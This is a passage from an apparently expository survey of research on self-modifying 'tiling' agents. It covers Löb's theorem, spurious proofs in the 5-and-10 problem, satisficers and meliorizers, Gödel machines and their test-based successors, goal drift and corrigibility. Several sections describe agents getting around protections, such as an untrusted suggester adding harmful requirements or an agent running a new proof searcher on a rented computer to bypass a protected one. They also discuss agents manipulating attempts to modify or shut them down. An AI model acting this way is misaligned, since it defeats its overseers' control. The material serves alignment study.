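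Löb's theorem can also help agents that share a theory. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains how it lets two copies of a program called FairBot cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. PA can verify from the programs' code that if PA proves "both cooperate", then both do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate. This works because the programs make the conclusion true by acting on the proof. The parent has no comparable way to establish "if T proves it, then it is true", because proving that blowing up a turbine is harmless does not make it harmless.

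A theory T that contains its own soundness schema satisfies the soundness condition, but an agent that uses T can put off pressing the button forever, as in the procrastination paradox. Pressing now is the fallback and is worth 1. Waiting leaves the agent's code unchanged and is worth whatever the next version achieves. Waiting is certain to install that version, which has the same design and the same fallback, also worth 1, and T's soundness schema covers its proofs. All four of the theorem's conditions hold, so T proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If the suggester proposes waiting with this proof, the verifier accepts it, at this step and at every later one. With ZFC in place of T, the proof fails at the soundness condition and the agent falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox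 in ZFC, and they want any solution to the obstacle to avoid bringing the paradox back.

With ZFC+7 for the parent and ZFC+6 for the successor, the soundness condition holds for any goal, but only seven rewrites are possible. The sequence C_n has no last theory, but C_n proves only that the Π1 theorems of C_(n+1) are true. The inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) generally isn't a Π1 sentence, because the model allows any definition of expected utility in the language of set theory. Using the C_n therefore requires restricting that definition.

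### Discounted utility as a Π1 sentence

Suppose the agent receives some utility between 0 and 1 at every step t = 0, 1, 2, … and gives step t the weight γ_t. The weights add up to a finite number c, so the distant future counts for less and less. Let u_t be the expected utility at step t if the agent takes the proposed action, and v_t the expected utility at step t if it takes the fallback action. The target theorem is now:

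γ_0·u_0 + γ_1·u_1 + γ_2·u_2 + … ≥ γ_0·v_0 + γ_1·v_1 + γ_2·v_2 + …

No finite calculation adds up infinitely many terms. But Fallenstein and Soares show that the inequality is equivalent to the following statement. For all numbers M and N,

(γ_0·u_0 + … + γ_M·u_M) + (γ_(M+1) + γ_(M+2) + …) ≥ γ_0·v_0 + … + γ_N·v_N.

The left side is the most the proposed action could be worth, given its results up to step M, since it assumes the maximum utility of 1 at every later step. The right side is the least the fallback could be worth, given its results up to step N, since it assumes a utility of 0 at every later step. If the proposed action is at least as good as the fallback, the left side is never below the right side. Conversely, both sides approach the true totals as M and N grow, so if the statement holds for all M and N, the original inequality holds too.

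The left side still contains an infinite sum of weights, but that sum equals c − (γ_0 + … + γ_M). If c, the weights and the expected utilities are all fractions that a computer can calculate, the computer can check the inequality for any given M and N, so the target theorem is a Π1 sentence.

For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. Suppose a successor that uses C_(n+1) claims to have proved that an action is at least as good as its fallback, but the action yields 0.3 at every step and the fallback yields 0.4. After three steps, the action could still be worth up to 0.3875, and the fallback is certain to be worth only 0.35. After four steps, the action can be worth at most about 0.344, and the fallback is worth at least 0.375. A short calculation therefore refutes the claim. C_n proves that C_(n+1) is consistent, so C_(n+1) cannot prove the claim. A parent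 that uses C_n can therefore trust the successor's target theorems. The successor can likewise trust those of an agent that uses C_(n+2), and the chain can continue without limit.

The rewriting relies on the words "at least as good". The claim that an action is strictly better is a Σ1 sentence, because if it is true, a long enough calculation confirms it. An agent that insists on strict improvements could still conclude that the successor will do at least as well as the new fallback, but it would then have to prove that the new fallback is strictly better than the old one.

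Fallenstein and Soares say that this leads to a theorem like the one for a single expected utility, but they omit the full proof for lack of space. Among other things, the proof has to show that the parent and the successor weigh the future in the same way. Suppose each uses the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, counting from its own first step. The parent, at step 0, prefers a utility of 0.9 at step 2 (worth 0.1) to 0.3 at step 1 (worth 0.075). The successor, which starts at step 1, values the same two options at 0.225 and 0.3, so it prefers the earlier one. The successor may then prove that an action is an improvement by its own weights when it is a loss by the parent's. This problem disappears if the weights shrink by the same factor at each step, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 do, or if the successor keeps using the parent's weights.

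Discounting also stops the agents from putting off pressing the button. Let the utility be 1 at every step from the moment somebody presses the button, and 0 before that. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, pressing it immediately is worth 1, and waiting even one step is worth at most 1/2. No sound theory proves that waiting is as good, so the first agent presses the button. But an agent with these weights hardly cares about the distant future. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asks whether there is any length of time after which the end of a wonderful civilization would be almost as good as its lasting forever. For this agent there is, since everything after the tenth step is worth less than a thousandth of the total.

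### Using the theorem at every step

This theorem does not let an agent using the C_n approve leaving itself unchanged, because its next version would have to use C_(n+1). *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls it undesirable that such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. The post also discusses whether an agent can trust its own notes. For example, an agent whose memory is full might write down a theorem it has proved and reread it later. If it used C_4 when it wrote the note and uses C_5 now, it cannot prove that C_4 is consistent, since C_4 would then prove its own consistency. Each version can trust the next, but relying on the note requires a later version to trust an earlier one.

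Building this kind of trust into real proof software has also turned out to be laborious. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in the proof checker HOL4. It assumes that a very large infinite cardinal exists, which lets HOL construct a model of its own logic. If HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model, and the software proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. With an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, the method could be extended to model polymorphism, a later name for the approach in which agents prove safety for κ more steps.

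Ramana Kumar and his colleagues then tried to apply model polymorphism to Botworld agents and check every detail by machine. In a 2019 interview with Creighton, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Kumar said that they had built much of the necessary infrastructure and better understood what a prototype would require. He also said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in HOL had been a massive undertaking.

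## Why utility maximizers fail and agents with a fallback succeed

The 2014 agent takes any action that is provably at least as good as its fallback. It might seem more natural to look for the best action available, since decision theory usually describes a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility. Let V(b) be the expected utility of an action b. An agent that acts on proofs in a theory T could follow any of these rules:

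- A maximizer performs b only after proving that V(b) ≥ V(c) for every other available action c.
- A satisficer performs b only after proving that V(b) ≥ θ, where θ is a bar that its designers fixed in advance.
- A meliorizer (from the Latin for "better") has a fallback action f. It performs b only after proving that V(b) ≥ V(f), and performs f if it finds no such proof. Some versions require V(b) > V(f).

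The Löbian obstacle affects all of these agents if their successors reason in the same theory. A maximizer has further problems even when it can trust its successor's theory.

### Proving that nothing else is better

Suppose a parent can install either of two control programs, A and B, at its power station. It has proved from their code that A will be worth at least 0.56 and B at least 0.55. A satisficer with a bar of 0.5 can install either one. A maximizer cannot install A until it proves that B's suggester will never find anything that makes B worth more than A, because B might turn out to be worth 0.9.

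Trusting the proofs of a successor, B, guarantees the parent a minimum, because every action B takes will have passed a check, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how well B could do. That limit has to cover everything B might discover, which the parent cannot foresee if B is better at finding plans. The parent's alternatives also include every other program it could write, and waiting while it looks for a better one.

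The parent might instead build a successor, A, that is itself a maximizer. Suppose A acts only after proving that its action is the best one available to it, and A can achieve anything the parent could achieve in some other way. Then no alternative is better than building A, if A acts. But the parent would have to prove that A will find a proof that its action is best, which generally requires the parent to do A's search itself.

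Ordinary actions raise the same difficulty. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein writes that realistic agents usually can't find the optimal action, let alone prove that it is optimal. The 2025 results of Demski and colleagues are about maximizers that don't rely on proof.

### The 5-and-10 problem

A maximizer can also fail with only two options and trivial arithmetic. Suppose an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own source code and the rules of the game. It searches for proofs of "if I take the 5, I get u" and "if I take the 10, I get v", for some numbers u and v, and then takes the bill with the higher number. Slepnev had proposed such agents as a model of updateless decision theory. One would expect the agent to find the numbers 5 and 10 and take the $10.

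But suppose the agent first finds a proof that "if I take the $10, I get $1". It compares $1 with $5 and takes the $5. Because it didn't take the $10, the statement it proved is true, as is any "if" statement with a false condition. The agent relied only on true statements and made no logical error, but it still got $5 less than it could have.

Fallenstein says only that nothing obviously rules this out. Slepnev had already shown in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that it can happen. His agent checks a proof it receives from another program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". The other program searches all possible proofs in T until it finds a proof of X, then passes that proof to the agent.

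1. Suppose T proves X. The program then finds a proof, and the agent checks it and takes the $5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because the agent did take the 5.
3. So if T proves X, then X is true. T can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem T proves X.
4. The program therefore does find a proof of X, and the agent takes the $5.

This makes it risky to combine a maximizer with an untrusted suggester. The proof of X would pass any correct verifier, but the agent loses money by acting on it. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions.

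Even a suggester that isn't hostile can mislead the agent. The rules of the game might include a long, pointless calculation before the $10 is paid out. A straightforward proof that taking the $10 yields $10 has to include this calculation, so it gets longer. The misleading proof doesn't need the calculation and stays about as short as before. An agent that looks at short proofs first, which seems harmless, could then find the misleading one. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payment of $0, the agent might take the right bill because of the misleading proof.

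*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent can mislead itself without any outside program. For each bill, the agent goes through the possible payoffs u, asks an oracle whether PA proves "if I take this bill, I get u", and records the first u for which the answer is yes. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill.

1. PA proves that taking the 5 yields 5, so the agent records 5 for that bill.
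2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5. Then PA proves that it doesn't take the 10, and therefore also "if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The agent records 0 for the $10 bill and takes the $5.
3. So if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, it does. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes the 5. Since PA is sound, it does.

The argument requires the agent to know the order in which it tries the payoffs. If PA could not prove which statement the agent would find first, step 2 would fail.

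Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called playing chicken with the universe. Before doing anything else, the agent checks, for each action, whether PA proves that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. This would make a theorem of PA false, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent leaves the $10, which is the premise the misleading proof needs.

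Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this simple kind have essentially no other way to guarantee the best result. If an agent knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, it must try the highest possible payoff first for every action, which has the same effect as Nesov's rule. But Benson-Tilsen isn't wholly satisfied with this rule, because the agent deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself. The agent also might not keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. This second problem is more serious for a tiling agent, because its successors might not be protected.

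Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 cannot calculate its expected utility given that it takes the $10, because the calculation divides by a probability of zero. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a remedy that corresponds to playing chicken. The agent occasionally picks at random from all its actions, so it has some experience of the results of actions it normally wouldn't take.

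### A fixed bar

A satisficer avoids the 5-and-10 problem because it reasons only about the action it takes. As Fallenstein points out, its rule is the 2013 criterion with "the utility is at least θ" as the goal. Suppose θ is $7. The agent can prove that if it takes the $10, it gets at least $7. If T is sound, the agent never finds such a proof for the $5, because if it did, it would take the $5 and get less than $7, contradicting what it had proved.

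A satisficer can also approve a successor more easily, because it only has to show that the result will meet its threshold. The successor's proofs guarantee that minimum, so the satisficer doesn't need to consider how well another successor might have done.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a lottery to show what this costs. Suppose the bar is 2 × 10^15 and the agent has found a plan worth 10^16, five times as much. The agent could carry out the plan. It could also set up a lottery that carries out the plan with probability 30%, does nothing with probability 60%, and causes a loss of 10^16 with probability 10%. The expected utility of the lottery is

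0.3 × 10^16 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^15.

The lottery just meets the satisficer's threshold, so the satisficer may choose it. It would then be accepting a one-in-ten chance of a disaster as large as the plan's benefit, even though it could get that benefit for certain.

A higher bar would exclude this lottery, but the designers would need to know in advance how well the agent can do. If they set the bar at 10^16 and the best plan is worth 9 × 10^15, the agent does nothing. Even a parent that would never set up the lottery itself can approve a successor that does, because it only has to prove that the successor's actions reach the bar.

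### A fallback instead of a bar

A meliorizer compares its options with its fallback, the action it would otherwise take, so the designers don't have to guess how much is achievable. But this comparison again involves an action that the agent may not take. In Fallenstein's simple version, the agent looks for proofs of "if I take action b, the utility is m" and "if I take my fallback, the utility is n", with m greater than n. If it finds both within a time limit, it takes b.

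If the fallback is to take the $10, the agent may find a proof of "if I take the 10, I get 1" and take the $5 instead, which again makes the statement true. This defeats the purpose of the fallback, since the agent would have gotten $10 if it had found no proof. Fallenstein notes that one can easily adapt Slepnev's construction to produce such an agent.

Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by changing what the agent compares. Their target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)), contains no "if". EU is a function defined in set theory, with a value for every observation and every action, whatever the agent does. In the game with the two bills, EU is 5 for taking the $5 and 10 for taking the $10. A proof that the agent leaves the $10 alone implies nothing about the value of EU for taking it. T can prove that this value is 10, so if T is consistent, it doesn't also prove that the value is 1.

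The definition matters just as much when the agent builds a successor. The parent must show that the new fallback would be good enough if the successor always used it, even though the successor will probably do something else much of the time. With an ordinary "if", the parent might be able to prove this claim just by proving that the successor will sometimes depart from its fallback. With EU′, the parent instead compares two definite numbers for each observation.

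Soares gets the same effect in a causal graph by comparing E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] across actions. Here do(A := a) sets the agent's variable A from outside, whereas do(b) in the 2013 criterion only states that an action takes place. Even if the agent can prove that it will take the $5, setting A to "take the $10" still leads to $10 in the graph.

Both methods require the designers to separate the agent's choice from the rest of the world, which can be hard if the world contains other agents like it. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, and each can take the 5 or the 10. Taking the 5 pays $5. Taking the 10 pays $10 if both copies take it and nothing otherwise. The copies run the same program, so they always choose alike. But if one copy sets its own variable to "take the 10", the other copy's variable doesn't change. If the graph has the other copy taking the $5, the calculation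 favors the $5, and both copies get $5 when they could have had $10 each. Benson-Tilsen also notes that each policy could be evaluated by inserting it into the program that describes the world. He uses proofs about the agent's own choice instead because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical reasoning.

A meliorizer can also accept a poor improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the example of an asteroid that will kill everyone on Earth if the agent does nothing, which is its fallback. A plan that deflects the asteroid but kills half of humanity is far better than the fallback, so the agent may carry it out even if another plan would save everyone. The worse the fallback, the worse the plans the agent may accept. The agent may also choose the lottery from the previous example, since 2 × 10^15 is more than the zero it would get by doing nothing.

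The agent could reduce the damage by treating the first proposal that passes as its new fallback instead of acting on it immediately. It could then ask the suggester for something provably better, and repeat this until time runs out. It would end up with the best plan that the suggester had offered and could prove to be an improvement. This doesn't help if the suggester withholds the better plan.

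### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is an older design for a program that rewrites itself based on proofs. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that starts with an ordinary program for its task, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the possible environments, the rewards and the machine's initial code. The utility is usually the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime, including any penalty for computing time.

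The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that running it now has higher utility than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine is thus a meliorizer whose fallback is to carry on unchanged. Schmidhuber argues that this makes each rewrite globally optimal. A machine that carries on keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the value of carrying on includes every rewrite it might find. A proof that switching now is better therefore shows that none of them is worth waiting for. "Globally optimal" means better than whatever the machine would otherwise have gone on to do, so the rewrite may still be much worse than the best possible one. The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can have false consequences,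 as with the infinite sequences of theories, so the conclusion requires the axioms to be sound.

The strength of this comparison also makes it hard to prove. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the machine has found a rewrite worth 0.8. It has to prove that carrying on unchanged is worth less than 0.8. But if its axioms are inconsistent, it might later accept a faulty proof in favor of the best possible rewrite, worth 1. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent.

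The machine has to prove that the rewrite is better, so it must rule out even the unlikely case in which a contradiction rescues it. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed rule, under which the machine rewrites itself if it can prove the change makes things no worse. This helps only if the rewrite is provably the best possible, because otherwise the machine must still rule out the case in which carrying on is worth 1.

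The argument does not rule out every rewrite. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which would be worth the negligible time needed to make it. If the faster searcher goes through the same proofs in the same order, it finds everything the old one would have found, but sooner, even if the axioms are inconsistent. So if finding results sooner always increases utility, the machine may be able to prove that the change is an improvement without proving its own consistency. A rewrite that changes what the machine does is harder to justify this way.

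The Löbian obstacle also applies if the new code is another Gödel machine with the same axioms. Schmidhuber says that a proof of the target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. That is true, but the machine generally can't find such a proof without showing that its successor's proofs will be reliable.

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, but replies that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". This reply is weak here because people who believe the axioms are sound can conclude that the machine will never accept a faulty proof, and approve a rewrite on that basis. The machine cannot draw this conclusion from the same axioms.

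The 2014 agent avoids the problem by having a fallback that doesn't depend on proofs. If the fallback is to leave the power station's settings alone, its value is the same whether or not the agent's theory is consistent. When deciding whether to approve a successor, the agent can then compare one simple fallback with another. But this approach doesn't guarantee that a new version is better than the present one.

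### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, drop the requirement of proof because they think most changes to an AI system can't in practice be proved beneficial. For example, an extra testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent but could confuse it in some settings. Their system makes a change and measures the result on a set of programming problems.

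The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the records of its own test, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The agents' language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the program that manages the archive stay the same throughout.

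After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best. They also carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the best agent solved 59.5%.

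Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A meliorizer that took the previous version as its fallback would have rejected both, cutting off the line that led to the best agent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always modified its latest working version, it did worse. Accepting a temporary loss is reasonable when the agents run in an isolated environment and a bad version wastes only computing time, but it would be a poor policy for agents that control a power station.

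The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, chooses parents by how well their descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal, which also judges a change by everything that follows from it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that two later systems reached 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, though with different language models. Such scores compare the beginning and end of a run. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that they don't show whether any single change addressed the failure that prompted it.

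Yudkowsky argued for proof on the grounds that small risks add up over many rewrites. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows that tests can limit the total risk if each test is stricter than the last. For a total risk of 5%, the kth test may have a probability of at most 0.05/(k(k + 1)) of accepting a change that is no improvement, which is 0.025 for the first test, about 0.008 for the second and about 0.000005 for the hundredth. These limits add up to 0.05 over infinitely many tests, so the probability that the system ever accepts a useless or harmful change is at most 5%. In a simulation with a weaker standard, where the system adopted any change that looked better on eight sample problems, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement.

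Strict tests need a lot of data. Suppose a change really improves the success rate by five percentage points, and we want the system to have a 90% chance of recognizing this. According to Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 9,500 sample problems are enough at the first test and about 20,000 at the hundredth. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its most promising agents on 200 problems.

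The guarantee is also narrower than the one Schmidhuber wanted. It covers the score on a fixed set of problems, but not how a change affects the search for later changes. The system is not allowed to alter the program that runs the tests and tracks the remaining risk. Wu and colleagues state that replacing this program would need a separate argument, because a certificate issued under the old rules does not authorize new ones.

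## Preserving the goal and preserving trust

When a parent regards its successor as "like me", this could mean that the successor has the same goal, that the successor's actions are certain to satisfy the parent's goal, or that the parent accepts the successor's reasoning as it accepts its own. The five-line proof of 2013 establishes a guarantee about the successor's actions. Line 2 relies on the successor's reasoning, but the proof never requires the two agents to have exactly the same goal.

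An agent can have any of these without the others. In the line of agents that starts with T+7, every successor has an exact copy of the goal, but the last one cannot approve a successor. In the sequence T−n, every parent can prove the guarantee for a successor with the same goal, but the guarantee may be false if the goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. Two chess programs with the same proof checker can accept each other's theorems about a position while trying to beat each other. The human helpers in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's virtual world may want anything and reason badly, but the verifier allows only actions that provably lead to ∅ or G.

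### Extra requirements

A parent that wants G can approve a successor that wants "G and B", where B is any further requirement. This successor performs an action b only after proving do(b) → (∅ ∨ (G ∧ B)). Whatever satisfies "G and B" also satisfies G, so a parent that trusts the successor's theory can conclude that b leads to ∅ or G. The rest of the parent's proof is unchanged.

The registers show where this can lead. Suppose a display shows a sum and a product, and G is to write two numbers that match. The payoffs are the same as before: $20, $0 or a loss of $1,000. The display shows one of four tasks, all equally likely:

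- sum 8, product 12 (the numbers are 2 and 6)
- sum 9, product 20 (4 and 5)
- sum 10, product 21 (3 and 7)
- sum 8, product 15 (3 and 5)

The first agent's goal is just G, and each later agent adds a requirement to its parent's goal. The agents' theories come from the sequence C_n, so every agent can trust a successor.

| Agent | Added requirement | Tasks it can solve | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
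| First | None | 4 | $20 |
| Second | The smaller number comes first | 4 | $20 |
| Third | The first number is odd | 2 | $10 |
| Fourth | The second number is larger than 6 | 1 | $5 |
| Fifth | At least one number is even | 0 | $0 |

Every approval in this line of agents is correct, and no agent loses $1,000. But the fifth agent never writes anything, even though all four tasks are easy.

The drift is also hard to reverse. The third agent counts "2 and 6" as a failure because the first number is even, so it cannot approve a successor with the original goal, because that successor might write that pair. Agents can add requirements freely, but they can drop one only if they can prove that the successor will meet it anyway.

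An untrusted suggester could exploit this. Suppose the goal is that a door is open by noon, and the suggester wants it opened with explosives. It can propose a successor whose goal is that the door is open by noon and off its hinges. The parent's verifier accepts the proof, and from then on every approved agent either blows up the door or does nothing. So an added requirement can not only make the agent miss opportunities but also introduce any harm that G does not exclude.

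The 2014 design allows the same drift. A successor that also insists on using only the first turbine satisfies the theorem's design condition. The parent still does at least as well as it would with its old fallback, but the successor may reject most of the good proposals it receives.

One could require the successor's verifier to accept every action that has a valid proof of the original sentence, which the parent can check by reading the code. But this rule would also exclude harmless restrictions, such as a limit on proof length, and it would not stop a suggester from proposing only actions that satisfy B.

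### Copying the goal

A simpler remedy is to copy the goal unchanged into every successor, or to store it in memory that no rewrite can change. If this also prevents changes to the exact sentence that the verifier requires, the agents in the table can no longer add requirements to that sentence.

An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal, because a successor with a different goal will usually look worse to it than one with the same goal. But if it cares only about how satisfied its later self will be, it has a reason to install a goal that any outcome satisfies. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues analyzed when a rational agent preserves its goals and when it subverts them. Moser and colleagues point out that this analysis takes the evaluation of outcomes as given. A tiling agent has to establish what a rewrite will lead to before it can evaluate the result,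 and wanting to keep its goal doesn't help it establish that.

A 2013 reply to the proposal of copying the goal was that the rest of the system must still interpret the goal in the same way. Suppose a file contains the instruction to keep a boiler at 80 degrees, and the old software uses Celsius but the new software uses Fahrenheit. The file is unchanged, but the boiler is now kept at about 27 degrees Celsius. Or suppose an agent wants to cure diseases, and its successor has an exact copy of this goal but also a false axiom that flipping any switch cures all diseases. The successor will flip switches, and it will have a valid proof from that axiom that doing so achieves the goal.

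This reply shows that copying the goal is not enough, but the designers could keep more of the system fixed. That worked for the Lean agents of Li and colleagues, because the meaning of the agents' goal, a proof that Lean accepts, depends only on the fixed programs. The meaning of a goal such as "the world is not destroyed" depends on the agent's whole understanding of the world. An agent that learns will have to revise that understanding, so the designers cannot keep everything that gives the goal its meaning fixed.

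The other reply is the objection to giving up the naturalistic principle. An agent that may never change its own proof searcher could write a new one on a rented computer and act on its results. The protected searcher would remain intact but no longer affect the agent's actions.

Whether this matters depends on the rule for outside actions. If that rule is strict enough to stop the agent from building a bad machine, the designers could apply it to rewrites too and would not need a special rule for them. If it is too weak, the special rule offers no guarantee. This is a convincing argument against relying on the special rule alone, but a weaker one against having it as a second layer of protection, since a rule that stops only direct edits could still prevent many accidents.

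Keeping a goal fixed also preserves any mistake the designers made in stating it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore allows goals to change if humans authorize the change. It also notes that a system may revise the mechanism that selects its successors. The revised mechanism could use different preferences or a looser standard for accepting changes, so someone has to check the earlier guarantees again. The survey cites experiments in which alignment-related results shifted over a limited number of updates, and it leaves open what happens over longer sequences.

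### Trust as not wanting to interfere

In Demski and colleagues' definition, which doesn't mention proof, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times. A set of properties tiles if the agent trusts its later self with respect to modifications that could remove those properties.

This reverses the default. In the 2013 approach, a parent builds no successor unless it finds a proof, whereas here it leaves the successor alone unless it sees an advantage in changing it. A parent may therefore "trust" a rather bad successor if the only available modification is to smash it. The paper makes explicit that this definition of trust depends on which modifications are possible.

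With a suitable set of modifications, however, an agent can use this kind of trust to detect the drift in the table. The first agent expects $20 from a successor with its own goal and $10 from one with the third agent's goal. It would prefer to remove the latter's extra requirements if it could do so at no cost, so it doesn't trust that successor, even though both successors meet the 2013 criterion.

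Demski and colleagues also apply the definition to people. A person trusts an AI if they would not want to change its decisions. An AI that trusts people in the same sense doesn't try to encourage, prevent or manipulate their attempts to modify it or shut it down. Researchers call this property corrigibility.

According to the paper, a desirable property probably won't tile by itself. For example, if the argument that an agent will stay cautious relies on accurate records of past accidents, the agent must also keep those records accurate, and whatever ensures that must last too. So one usually has to show that a whole design tiles.

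Demski and colleagues hope to get further with probabilities than with proofs. Their agents maximize expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, doing what they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't derive a tiling result from this.

Without this choice, many agents would want to change how they decide. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only what it can still gain refuses to pay. If it knows this beforehand, it wants to rewire itself to pay, so its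 way of deciding doesn't tile. An updateless agent pays without being rewired, so it would gain nothing from the change.

### Choosing one action at a time

An updateless agent that picks its whole policy at once has no later decisions to trust. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose somebody asks an agent twice to press a green or a red button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. The agent knows whether it is making the first or the second choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that it will press green on the other occasion, pressing green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4, so it presses red. If it could rewire itself on the first occasion to press green on the second, it would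 prefer to do that and press green now, which would get it $10.

Any tiling theorem for such an agent has to exclude this case. The paper's second theorem assumes the trust, while the third is an attempt to derive it from what the agent knows about how it decides.

Consider a choice now and a choice later. A self-modifying action m consists of some outward behavior a now and a change to the code that forces the later choice to be c. The theorem assumes that each self-modification fixes exactly one other choice and cannot force further self-modifications. It also makes a fairness assumption, that m is worth as much as doing a now and taking c later without any rewiring. The argument then goes as follows:

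1. By fairness, m is worth no more than V, the expected utility of the best pair of choices, where the first choice involves no self-modification.
2. Suppose the agent acts as well as it can now and later takes whichever action belongs to the best pair. It expects at least V from this, even though it may not know yet which action that will be. The paper calls this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
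3. The agent is certain that this later action is also the one that will look best by itself.
4. The agent is certain that it will in fact take the action that looks best by itself.
5. So if it acts as well as it can now and leaves its later choice alone, it expects at least V. It has no reason to prefer m.

With the two buttons, line 3 fails. The best pair is green and green, but red looks better by itself.

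The agent knows the rule it will use to choose later but doesn't have to know the choice itself, so the theorem is formally consistent with the Vingean principle. But Demski and colleagues say line 2 almost violates that principle, because the agent must know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move without knowing the move.

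Line 2 rules out ordinary self-doubt. Suppose an agent must choose between two turbines tomorrow. It currently rates the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.7, but it expects only 0.75 from leaving the choice open because it suspects it may make a mistake in tomorrow's comparison. It therefore expects to do better by rewiring itself to pick the first turbine.

An agent that wrongly expects 0.9 from its own choice doesn't have this problem, and the theorem applies to it. The theorem therefore shows that the agent won't modify itself, whether or not that is wise. In the 2013 work, the parent required a guarantee about its successor's actions. Here it only has to rate those actions highly enough, and the theorem doesn't require the rating to be accurate.

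The theorem also keeps the agent's utility function and initial beliefs fixed. Its self-modifications force particular choices but don't install a new goal or a new way of reasoning. A successor with the goal "G and B" can be represented only as a list of changed choices, and each action can change only one choice.

Demski and colleagues think this limit can be loosened but not removed, especially for agents that learn. No agent can finish observing the consequences of a permanent change, so it can't learn from experience how good such changes are. They present their theorems as sketches and note that the third needs an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano and others had proposed a way to do this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out.

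An agent with limited time to think may also start with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, so doing what it would have committed to at that point is a poor policy. The paper explains what it should do instead with a variant of the coin game, in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if it thinks the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. They conjecture conditions under which this would yield a better tiling theorem but do not have a proof.

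### Later work

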